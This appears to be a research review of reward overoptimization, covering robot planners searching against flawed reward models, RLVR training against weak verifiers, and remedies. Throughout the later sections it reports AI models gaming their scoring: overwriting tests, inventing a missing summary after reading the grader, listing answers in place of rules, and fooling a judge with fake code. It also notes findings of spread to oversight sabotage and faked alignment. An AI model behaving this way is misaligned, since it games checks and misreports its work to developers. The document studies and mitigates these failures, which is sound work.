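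Their reward model is a small neural network trained on pairs of short motion clips, each pair labelled by which clip is better. For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the labels came from crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs respectively. For a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, most labels came from a program that imitates a noisy human judge. The two researchers also labelled some of the arm's clips themselves, without knowing which was better, and could answer "can't tell". The planner simulated its candidates with the same physics that governed the robot, so it predicted the result of each action without error.

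Higher numbers are better here, and the brackets give successful runs:

| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Gentle search, reward model | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
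| Hard search, reward model | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

The worst result came on the drawer task with human labels. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but hard search on top of the same policy opened it in none of twenty runs, and its true return was 76% lower. The success rate was also zero at every temperature tested at or below 0.1.

The arm's cloned policy learned from ten scripted demonstrations, without using the reward model. So the comparison supports the part of Millidge's argument about imitation, but it doesn't show how a policy trained by RL on this reward model would have done.

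Search was sometimes safe, and sometimes useful. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search on the drawer task scored 948, better than gentle search (899) and the cloned policy. On a window-opening task it helped with every number of labels tried. But on the plate task, hard search still reduced the return from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels. Hopper has a separate problem, since hard search gave worse results there even with the true reward. The planner looks 20 steps ahead, and the hopper often falls over after that.

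Bakshi and Bose also plotted the gain in true return against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Within each task, the points fell close to a single curve. The same planner produced three of the four regimes. The two walkers gained at first and then lost, the drawer and the plate (with 500 labels) lost from the start, and the window gained throughout.

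### Why a good test score gave no warning

The reward models passed the usual check, which measures how often a model correctly orders labelled pairs held out of training. Accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.97. The model trained on human drawer labels scored highest, yet the drawer never opened under hard search against that model.

The trouble seems to lie in the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose dropped 55 pairs at random, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never did, even with every remaining pair in the true order. Clearly different clips are easy to order, but a planner comparing 256 slight variations on the same movement needs the order of similar ones.

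A more informative check is how well the reward model ranks the planner's own 256 proposals. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-back pairs, but its scores for the proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper model looked poor on the labelled data, with a per-step correlation of 0.08, but ranked the planner's proposals well, with a correlation of 0.66.

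Recordings of the runs show two kinds of failure. With synthetic labels, the arm lifted into a part of the workspace that the labelled data didn't cover and stayed there. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the reward model overrated this region, which would be extremal Goodhart. With human labels, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the reward model's estimate of the episode fell as the amount of search increased. They interpret this as the winner's curse repeated at every step, with each plan looking good when the program chose it but worse when the program planned again.

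The evidence is limited because the study was small and ran entirely in simulation. The networks were also small, two people supplied the human labels for the arm, and most figures average ten runs.

### A verifier with known mistakes

A learned reward model's errors are hard to measure, so Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, built a verifier and deliberately introduced errors into it. Their robot ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A simulator predicted five steps of each, and the program picked the one with the highest score, which weighted safety and progress on the task equally. The researchers then made this simulator either misplace objects by around 10 centimetres, or make the arm respond too strongly or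 too weakly to commands. The robot itself moved in a correct simulator.

They ran 60 task cases ten times each, and counted a run as a safe completion if the robot did the task without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a simulated human hand. With a faulty verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over the three faults. An unbroken verifier raised them to 49.8%. Rule-breaking runs fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with a faulty verifier, compared with 4.5% with the unbroken one. So a verifier with quite serious faults kept about half the gain in safe completions and a fifth of the reduction in rule-breaking, and on average more search still helped.

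The reversals occurred in particular tasks. With misplaced objects, the robot handed over a soda can in five of ten runs with 5 candidates and in one of ten with 75. In the hardest tasks near a human, with an over-responsive simulator, safe completions fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and rule-breaking runs rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues say they chose these cases after seeing the results because they show the effect. When they repeated the human-safety comparison with more runs, safe completions still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a second group of tasks, on avoiding obstacles, showed a weaker pattern than before.

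Even that repeated case isn't a clean example of Goodhart's law, because the verifier's score for the chosen movements also fell between 30 and 75 candidates. A frying-pan task fits the definition better. The predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the correct score for the same movements fell from just above zero to just below it. But with the broken verifier, the robot almost never managed that task at any number of candidates, so there was little performance to lose.

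They also counted movements that the verifier passed as safe but that broke a rule. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, this count rose from 17 to 50 with one of the two faults in the arm's response and from 16 to 42 with the other. A filter that rejects every movement predicted to be unsafe can't catch these. With misplaced objects the count rose from 95 to 161, but this is weaker evidence because it leaves out decisions in which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 such decisions with 5 candidates and none with 75, so the count for 75 candidates includes hard situations that the count for 5 leaves out.

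### When a search can be trusted

Bakshi and Bose's drawer results suggest a rule, and they derive one. Consider the 256 proposals at one moment. Let $w_i$ be the factor by which the planner multiplies the weight of proposal $i$, so that every $w_i$ is 1 when it doesn't search, and measure how far it has moved by

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors over the same proposals. Only this spread matters, because an error shared by all the proposals changes no weights. The apparent gain from searching differs from the true gain by at most $\sigma s$. The bound is tight, because the errors could be largest on exactly the plans the planner favours. The guaranteed gain is therefore the apparent gain minus $\sigma s$.

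Suppose the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have half that spread. Sharing the weight equally among the best $k$ of 256 plans gives these figures, in the same units:

| Plans sharing the weight | Distance moved, $s$ | Apparent gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
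| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

The apparent gain from picking the single best of $N$ candidate plans grows very slowly, like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, while the possible loss grows like $\sqrt{N}$. The guarantee therefore gets worse without limit as $N$ increases.

Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from a softer rule, which gives no weight to plans that score below some cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far they score above it, with the temperature set so that $\lambda s = \sigma$. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the planner shouldn't search at all. With the errors measured on a suitable scale, some weighting can guarantee a gain exactly when the reward model's scores correlate positively with true returns over the proposals, which is why the correlation of 0.07 on the drawer was such a bad sign.

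They checked the rule in 2,042 situations where they could compute the true error spread. It never lost, and it gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but in its worst situations it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that makes 150 decisions in a row has a good chance of meeting one of those situations.

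The proof covers only the choice among proposals at one moment, not what happens beyond the 20 steps, where the hopper falls. A deployed robot also doesn't know the true error spread, so somebody has to estimate it.

### Choosing less sharply

The simplest remedy is to search less hard. Soft best-of-$n$ draws one of the $n$ candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. A temperature sets how strongly the scores affect the draw. Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a proxy that was right except in the top few percent of scores, where its ranking was reversed. With the top 5% reversed and about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen temperature gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-$n$. They also tested small reward models trained on preferences between 12,600 answers to each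 of 1,000 prompts, treating a stronger reward model's scores as the truth. As $n$ grew, the true score under best-of-$n$ peaked and then fell, while soft best-of-$n$ at the right temperature stayed at the peak. When the small model was wrong throughout, the best choice was a temperature at which its scores had no effect on the draw.

For Khattar's robot, the best soft setting raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% with an under-responsive simulator and from 47.8% to 52.2% with an over-responsive one. With misplaced objects, the gain was about one point. These figures slightly overstate the gains because each is the best of several temperatures on the same runs, which is a small winner's curse. Oddly, both soft results also beat the 49.8% that hard selection reached with the unbroken verifier. One likely reason is that even a correct simulation of five steps is only a proxy for finishing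 the task.

In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task with human labels, gentle search scored 851, while averaging the 256 proposals without using the reward model scored 852. Gentle search avoided the failure by effectively ignoring the reward model.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer unlike those the reward model normally scores, a method they call caution. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers on ordinary answers from the language model. The small network predicts those numbers badly on unusual answers, and the size of its error is the penalty. This form of pessimism requires only prompts for training, not correct answers.

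| Accuracy at the best $n$, then at $n = 512$ | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the fall in accuracy. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy then rises with every increase in $n$, but in their figures it falls 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer. They had trained the small network only on GSM8K, so its measure of how familiar an answer looked carried over to new kinds of problem better than the reward model's scores did.

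The penalty works partly by rewarding the expected format. It moved the wrong laundry answer from 1st place to 996th and the correct hamster answer from 976th to 1st, and Yu's team notes that the laundry answer hadn't followed the required layout. A penalty like this will also lower the score of a correct answer that is original. Making the small network better at its own task worsened the results, because it then predicted strange answers well too.

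Bakshi and Bose tried a version for robots. They trained five reward models on the same labels and subtracted one standard deviation of their scores from the average. On the drawer with synthetic labels, hard search then scored 801, up from 504, and succeeded in all ten runs. With human labels, it succeeded in one run out of ten, and on the plate it scored slightly worse than with no penalty. Disagreement among the models reveals regions that the labels never reached, but models trained on the same labels share many mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

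### Calibrating the search

Applying the rule that $\lambda s$ should equal $\sigma$ requires an estimate of $\sigma$, which Bakshi and Bose get from a small test. A person ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner, and the program computes the share $c$ of pairs that the reward model orders the same way. For roughly normal scores, $\sin(\pi(c - \tfrac12))$ estimates the correlation between learned and true returns. Agreement on 75 of the 100 pairs gives an estimate of about 0.71, and agreement on 60 gives only 0.31. If they agree on 50 or fewer, the program stops searching.

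When the true reward was used for ranking, this was the safest remedy they tried. It succeeded in all 50 runs on the drawer with synthetic labels, on the drawer with human labels, and on the plate. Much of that safety comes from searching little. With human labels, the program never searched, and the returns on the drawer and the plate with synthetic labels were 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's own returns. On the window, where search helps, searching so little reduced some of the gain.

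A real robot would need a person to rank the pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the program relied too heavily on the reward model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened every time. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left only the easy pairs and made the reward model look better than it was. After a correction for the ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings.

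Khattar and colleagues instead calibrated the balance between the verifier's safety score and its progress score. In the hardest tasks near a human, new weights combined with soft selection gave 86% safe completions with 75 candidates, against 70% for ordinary best-of-$n$. Across all 57 held-out cases, however, the new weights raised safe completions only slightly with an over-responsive simulator (from 52.3% to 53.9%) and lowered them with an under-responsive one (from 54.2% to 48.8%). With misplaced objects, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero. Safe completions then rose by about two percentage points, but rule-breaking also increased.

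### Labels from where the planner goes

The remedy that helped most on the drawer task was labelling behaviour that the planner's own search produced. Bakshi and Bose kept the budget at 500 synthetic labels. They trained a reward model on 250 ordinary pairs, let the planner search against it, then labelled 250 pairs from the planner's behaviour and retrained the model. Hard search against the retrained model scored 834, up from 504. Adding the penalty for disagreement among five models raised the score to 975, with ten successes in ten attempts. That score is about what 2,000 ordinary labels achieved and better than the cloned policy's 898.

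Without the penalty, the drawer still stayed shut in two of ten runs. The test covered one task and one round of relabelling, and a program did the labelling. With human labels, the pairs that mattered were those the labeller couldn't tell apart. Clips from a planner that makes small variations on one movement are likely to include many more such pairs.

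## Training a policy against an imperfect score

Bakshi and Bose could get their cloned policy back by switching off the planner. But training against a flawed score changes the policy's weights, so whatever the policy learns from the flaws remains after the developer stops using the score.

Most of the recent evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier checks each of the policy's answers and returns a reward. The verifier may be a set of software tests, another language model, or a program that compares the answer with a known solution.

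### How an exploit gets into the weights

Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It raises the probability of the answers above the average and lowers that of the others.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers. Seven are ordinary and score 0.4, and one happens to contain an exploit and scores 1. The average is 0.475, so the exploit scores 0.525 above average and each ordinary answer scores 0.075 below. The update makes the exploit more probable, so later groups contain more exploits. When five of the eight answers are exploits, the average is 0.775 and the three ordinary answers score 0.375 below it, so each loses probability faster than before. When all eight are exploits, every answer's score equals the average and the updates stop.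 This can happen without the policy aiming for reward, which fits Turner's view that an exploit can be a habit.

The average reward rises throughout, so it gives no warning. The analysis in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the share $p$ of answers that the verifier accepts into correct answers and hacks. If $q$ is the share of hacks among the accepted answers, then correct answers make up $p(1-q)$ of the total, and that share changes at the rate

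$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big] = (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

Training raises $p$, but correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first. For example, if the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 10% of those are hacks, 45% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 70% and 40% of those are hacks, only 42% are correct, although the reward has risen by 20 percentage points.

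Policies take longer to learn exploits that are harder to carry out. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained policies on problems with a hint in the prompt that revealed the answer. With a plain hint, the policy got nearly full reward within a few training steps. Disguising the hint as one, two or three steps of arithmetic (3×3+3 instead of 12) made learning progressively slower, but every run ended close to full reward. A policy can easily find a hint in the prompt by chance, however, unlike an exploit that earns reward only after many unusual steps.

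The timing of cheating also varies. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracked true reward in four models that learned to cheat. In two of them, cheating began at about the point where true reward stopped rising, as one would expect if the models could no longer improve honestly and could only score higher by cheating. In the other two, it began as true reward dropped, so cheating may have been displacing honest work.

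### A weak verifier and a strong one

A question about medicine or science often has no single correct answer for a program to check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to that question. A language model acts as the verifier and checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is roughly the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on such rubrics in medicine and science. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies judged the same answers by the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier wrongly credited about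 10% of the criteria in medicine and 20% in science, compared with about 5% for the strong one.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous check. They then worked out what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak verifier, start to end of training | Strong verifier, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
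| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

Even the starting shares are far above the verifiers' ordinary error rates. This is partly the winner's curse again, because the shares include only criteria that the verifier has just switched to crediting, and wrong credits are common among such switches. The strong verifier's shares showed no upward trend, so they could be mostly this kind of error.

The weak verifier's shares rose, which could mean that the policy was either collecting more wrong credits or running out of right ones. Other measurements suggest real damage. The panel's score levelled off while the weak verifier's kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.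 Models with two and four times as many parameters behaved the same way with the weak verifier in medicine.

Mahmoud's team also had a model classify all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In about a third of them, the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the verifier inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to trigger the kinds of mistakes the verifier was already making, rather than new kinds.

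#### When the rubric is the flaw

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. In medicine, with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained about one point for completeness and lost nearly three for conciseness, one for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

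Overall quality probably fell because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can be bloated or subtly false. During training, the policy's answers got longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once. Using a stronger verifier reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

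### A true score that a program can compute

In the rubric study, the true objective was the opinion of three language models, which might share blind spots with the verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain why access rules written for the study allowed or blocked a request, by citing the facts responsible. The rules depend on ten facts about the request, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authentication. These facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check all of them and find exactly which facts determine any decision.

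The true score combines precision (the share of cited facts that matter) with recall (the share of necessary facts that the explanation cites). The policy was trained for 150 steps against various simplified versions of this score, while the true score was recorded.

One simplified version, the sufficiency score, checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites every fact always passes. If three facts matter and the explanation cites those and five others, its sufficiency score is perfect, but its precision is only 3/8, so even with a recall of 1 its true score is about 0.55. The policy learned to add irrelevant facts in this way. On 96 cases from rules it had never seen, the sufficiency score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.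 The padded explanations were no longer than before, so a length limit would not have caught them.

The table compares several versions. Where it gives two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds. Before training, Arunkumar's team also tested each version on pairs of prepared explanations to see how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half.

| Score used in training | How often it preferred the worse explanation | Its value on training cases at the end | True score on unseen rules at the end |
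|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | 21% | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | 13% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Correct decision only | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Random errors, 5% per fact | 4% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Random errors, 15% per fact | 14% | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors, 30% per fact | 31% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| One rule missing | 2% to 4% | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |

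Checking only the decision did little harm, but the policy learned almost nothing from it. Every answer contained the right decision almost from the start, so all the rewards in a group were equal, and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. The score with a missing rule was often wrong but ranked explanations nearly correctly, and training mainly uses the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues say that random errors only dilute the training, but this seems to understate the harm. At error rates of 15% and 30%, the policy ended below its starting score of 0.731, about as low as with sufficiency. An error rate of 15% for each of ten facts corrupts about 80% of all scores. Unlike with sufficiency, the noisy score fell along with the true one, so this was not overoptimization, and a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

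In the original runs, the damage was roughly proportional to how often the score ranked the worse explanation higher, multiplied by the share of training steps that had any effect. The damage grew about 2.3 times as fast for scores that overrate explanations as for scores that underrate them. Overrating gives the policy a bad behaviour to move toward, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

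Ten further runs with the sufficiency score, on different software and with two different models, lowered the true score by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The true score fell in all ten, but only seven of the drops were clearly distinguishable from zero. Most of the explanations tested for the smaller effect failed. In one test, a model that began with little skill at the task was hardly affected, but the same model was hurt five times as much after better preparation. A policy apparently has to be fairly good at a task before it can exploit the scoring.

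### Fooling a judge with nonsense

Meta's Gaia2 is a benchmark where an agent does errands on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with those a human annotator planned. It checks details such as which email to answer by exact match, and uses a language model to judge free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) used an early version of this verifier as the reward for RL.

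On search tasks, the agent's only scored action is to send the user the answer. It learned to fill this message with strings that looked like increasingly complicated code. In an example from Froger and colleagues, the user asks which contact appears most often in the calendar. The agent replies that it will count the events, then writes nested conditional statements that contain no answer. The judge model accepted this reply. They added a general check on the style of messages, and the exploit did not return in later runs.

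The current verifier agrees with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts. Ordinary agents produced those attempts, so the figure is weaker evidence that the verifier would be accurate on an agent trained against it for thousands of attempts. The drawer-opening reward models had the same problem. They were accurate on ordinary examples but made bad errors on the ones that optimization produced.

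### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some training methods never build a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution for RL with a KL penalty. If a policy $\pi$ is that solution, then apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward of an answer must be

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO treats this expression as the policy's own implied reward. It takes pairs of answers that people have compared and adjusts the weights until the preferred answer in each pair has the higher implied reward. The policy generates no answers during training, so the cycle of sampling and reinforcing an exploit can't occur.

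Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment methods overoptimize too. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As they let the policies move further from the base policy, the win rate rose and then fell, as it does in RL. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL described these results well, but a quadratic in the same variable fitted about equally well.

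With a loose penalty, most policies performed best after seeing a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to decline almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. These curves could be off in places because GPT-4's preferences are also a proxy.

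Rafailov and colleagues blame the training objective for leaving too much undetermined, because it depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards. A policy can satisfy it by making the preferred answer half as likely as before and the rejected answer a hundredth as likely. The probability taken from both then goes to answers that nobody compared. They observed that preferred answers become less likely during this kind of training, both early on, while quality improves, and later, while it falls.

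The summaries also got longer, but length was only part of the problem. With a length penalty, quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may even have made the fall worse. Other training statistics were poor predictors of quality. Among policies of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy on labelled pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's summaries.

These results complicate Millidge's argument about fixed datasets, which is about a policy that models a collection of good answers. The DPO dataset is also fixed, but it contains comparisons, and a policy that fits them more and more closely can end up far from every answer in the data.

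### Exploits in released models

Companies now train most of their strongest language models with some reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a 2025 report mainly about OpenAI's o3, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that recent frontier models were cheating in realistic software tasks. Other researchers have seen models overwrite the tests meant to check their code, or make a program exit early so that it appears to pass.

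In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether models also exploit flawed scoring outside coding. Five of their eight settings involve no code. In one setting, a model must record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by logging an invalid one, such as a colleague's. In another, a model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented the missing summary. Every model they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, exploited the scoring at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

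To see whether RL was responsible, they compared four open models with versions that developers had further trained to reason, mostly through RL. The reasoning version exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged over settings, the increase was 301% for coding tasks and 43% for the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the original models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to be able to cheat. But the increase outside coding is hard to explain as a memorized trick, because much of the RL had been on maths and code.

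Comparisons between companies give similar but weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found near-zero exploit rates in tool-using agents for which RL was one part of a broader training process, such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o. Rates were higher in models such as o3 and R1-Zero, where RL for reasoning dominated the later training. The models also differ in many other ways, including how much safety training they had.

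*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the verifier. Its puzzles describe a set of trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A verifier that only checks whether the rule sorts these trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound ones. GPT-5-mini sometimes wrote out the list, and GPT-5 sometimes disguised it as a rule that named specific cars. The models without this kind of RL, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never did either.

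They then trained two copies of one model with identical settings but different verifiers. The first copy's verifier accepted lists in place of rules. The second copy's verifier renamed the trains and cars before checking an answer, which breaks a list but not a real rule. Partway through training, the first copy began to earn more reward than the renaming check would have given it, and the gap kept widening. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle, but it shows that the weakness in the verifier caused the behaviour.

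### More reasoning at run time

Millidge's argument rested partly on the premise that extra computation at run time adds no pressure on the proxy. When a model reasons before answering, more reasoning might give it a chance to reconsider an impulsive exploit, but it might also help the model carry out an exploit that takes planning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited the scoring more often at high effort, though for three of them the error bars overlapped. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models exploited the scoring most, or tied for most, with no reasoning.

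Helff and colleagues found a much stronger effect in GPT-5-mini. On the same set of puzzles, it gave no lists at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. About 70% of the high-effort lists came from the hardest quarter of the puzzles. A list takes little computation to write, so the model probably didn't need the extra reasoning to produce one. Perhaps it looked for a rule, failed, and fell back on a list that would pass, whereas at low effort it gave up sooner with a wrong rule.

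Longer tasks also seem to bring more exploitation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploitation rates rose with the number of steps in a task and jumped sharply at five steps. The rise was much steeper for the models trained mainly by RL for reasoning. The agent can't check its results on the fifth and sixth steps, because they depend on hidden data or on the grader's own calculation, so the jump may be due more to that than to length.

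None of these models could use the training verifier at run time, so they relied on what they had learned in training and on the scoring information in the prompt. The premise is therefore wrong for some reasoning models, but the effect is small and inconsistent compared with that of RL itself.

### Exploits on new tasks

The results so far suggest that many exploits carry over to tasks outside training, and so still matter once training ends. Arunkumar's team tested their padding policy on 14 real, publicly available sets of access rules, with facts that it had never seen, and it still cited nearly everything. Its recall was 0.965, and its precision of 0.702 was tied for the lowest of all the versions. Its combined score was nevertheless the highest, because that score favoured citing many facts on these rules. A developer who looked only at the combined score would therefore have picked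 the padding policy as the best model.

Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat in their training environment also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder set, LeetCode, perhaps because cheating was also harder there.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether teaching a model good values beforehand would stop it from learning to cheat. The researchers took gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and versions of it that had been through character training, which teaches a model to follow a set of rules or hold certain values. They trained all of them by RL on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then measured cheating on new coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. Character training did not prevent the models from learning to cheat.

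A policy can also get better at finding exploits in general. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes using RL to train models to find loopholes in regulations. Models trained only on historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in invented regulations than models trained directly on the invented ones. That figure is for the best of several checkpoints, so it is somewhat inflated.

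Most of this spread is the same kind of exploit appearing in a similar task. Spread to different kinds of misbehaviour is more worrying. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found it, including a 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking in production RL. The effects they list include more sabotage of code and of human oversight, and more pretending to share the developers' goals during training.

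### Remedies during training

Improving the verifier is the fix with the best evidence. Helff's renaming check removed the exploit completely, and Mahmoud's stronger verifier cut wrong credits to about a seventh. But better verification usually costs more. GPT-OSS-120B is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, and such costs are partly why developers use weak verifiers. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, also found that scores became less trustworthy as they became cheaper and more frequent.

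A developer can also test a verifier before training against it, as Arunkumar and colleagues did, using only prepared examples whose true quality is known and no policy. Their test identified in advance which versions of the verifier the policy would exploit, but it could not predict how much damage this would do. Based on the same results, they advise developers who have to choose to prefer a verifier that underrates answers to one that overrates them. They also advise that a score for including the right things should penalize including the wrong ones.

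Another proposal, from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), is to score the method as well as the result by penalizing bad methods in training. The paper does not test this. It conjectures that models guess an answer and check it, instead of deriving it, because RL on final answers always favours a guess over giving up. Arunkumar's results support the proposal only in part. Scoring the reasons exactly improved the policy, but the policy exploited the sufficiency score, which also scored reasons.

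Developers often wait for an exploit to appear and then close it. This worked for Froger and colleagues, at least in their later runs. It worked less well with the regulations, where RL kept finding new loopholes after each correction and the policy learned to describe its exploits in the language of compliance. One reason may be that a message to a phone user offers few ways to fool a judge, while a realistic set of regulations has many weak points that interact.

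Collecting new labels on the policy's own behaviour goes further than fixing one exploit at a time, because it can correct errors that nobody has noticed. Bakshi and Bose's relabelling helped in this way, but it repaired a reward model used for search rather than for training a policy. Wan and colleagues describe a related method for robots, PEBBLE, which rescores all the robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes. This stops the policy from learning from scores that the developer already knows are out of date, but it doesn't correct the new reward model's remaining mistakes.

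Stopping early is the easiest remedy, but the developer has to know when to stop. In Mahmoud's runs with the weak verifier, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions, and the signal measures how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being told. In all four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

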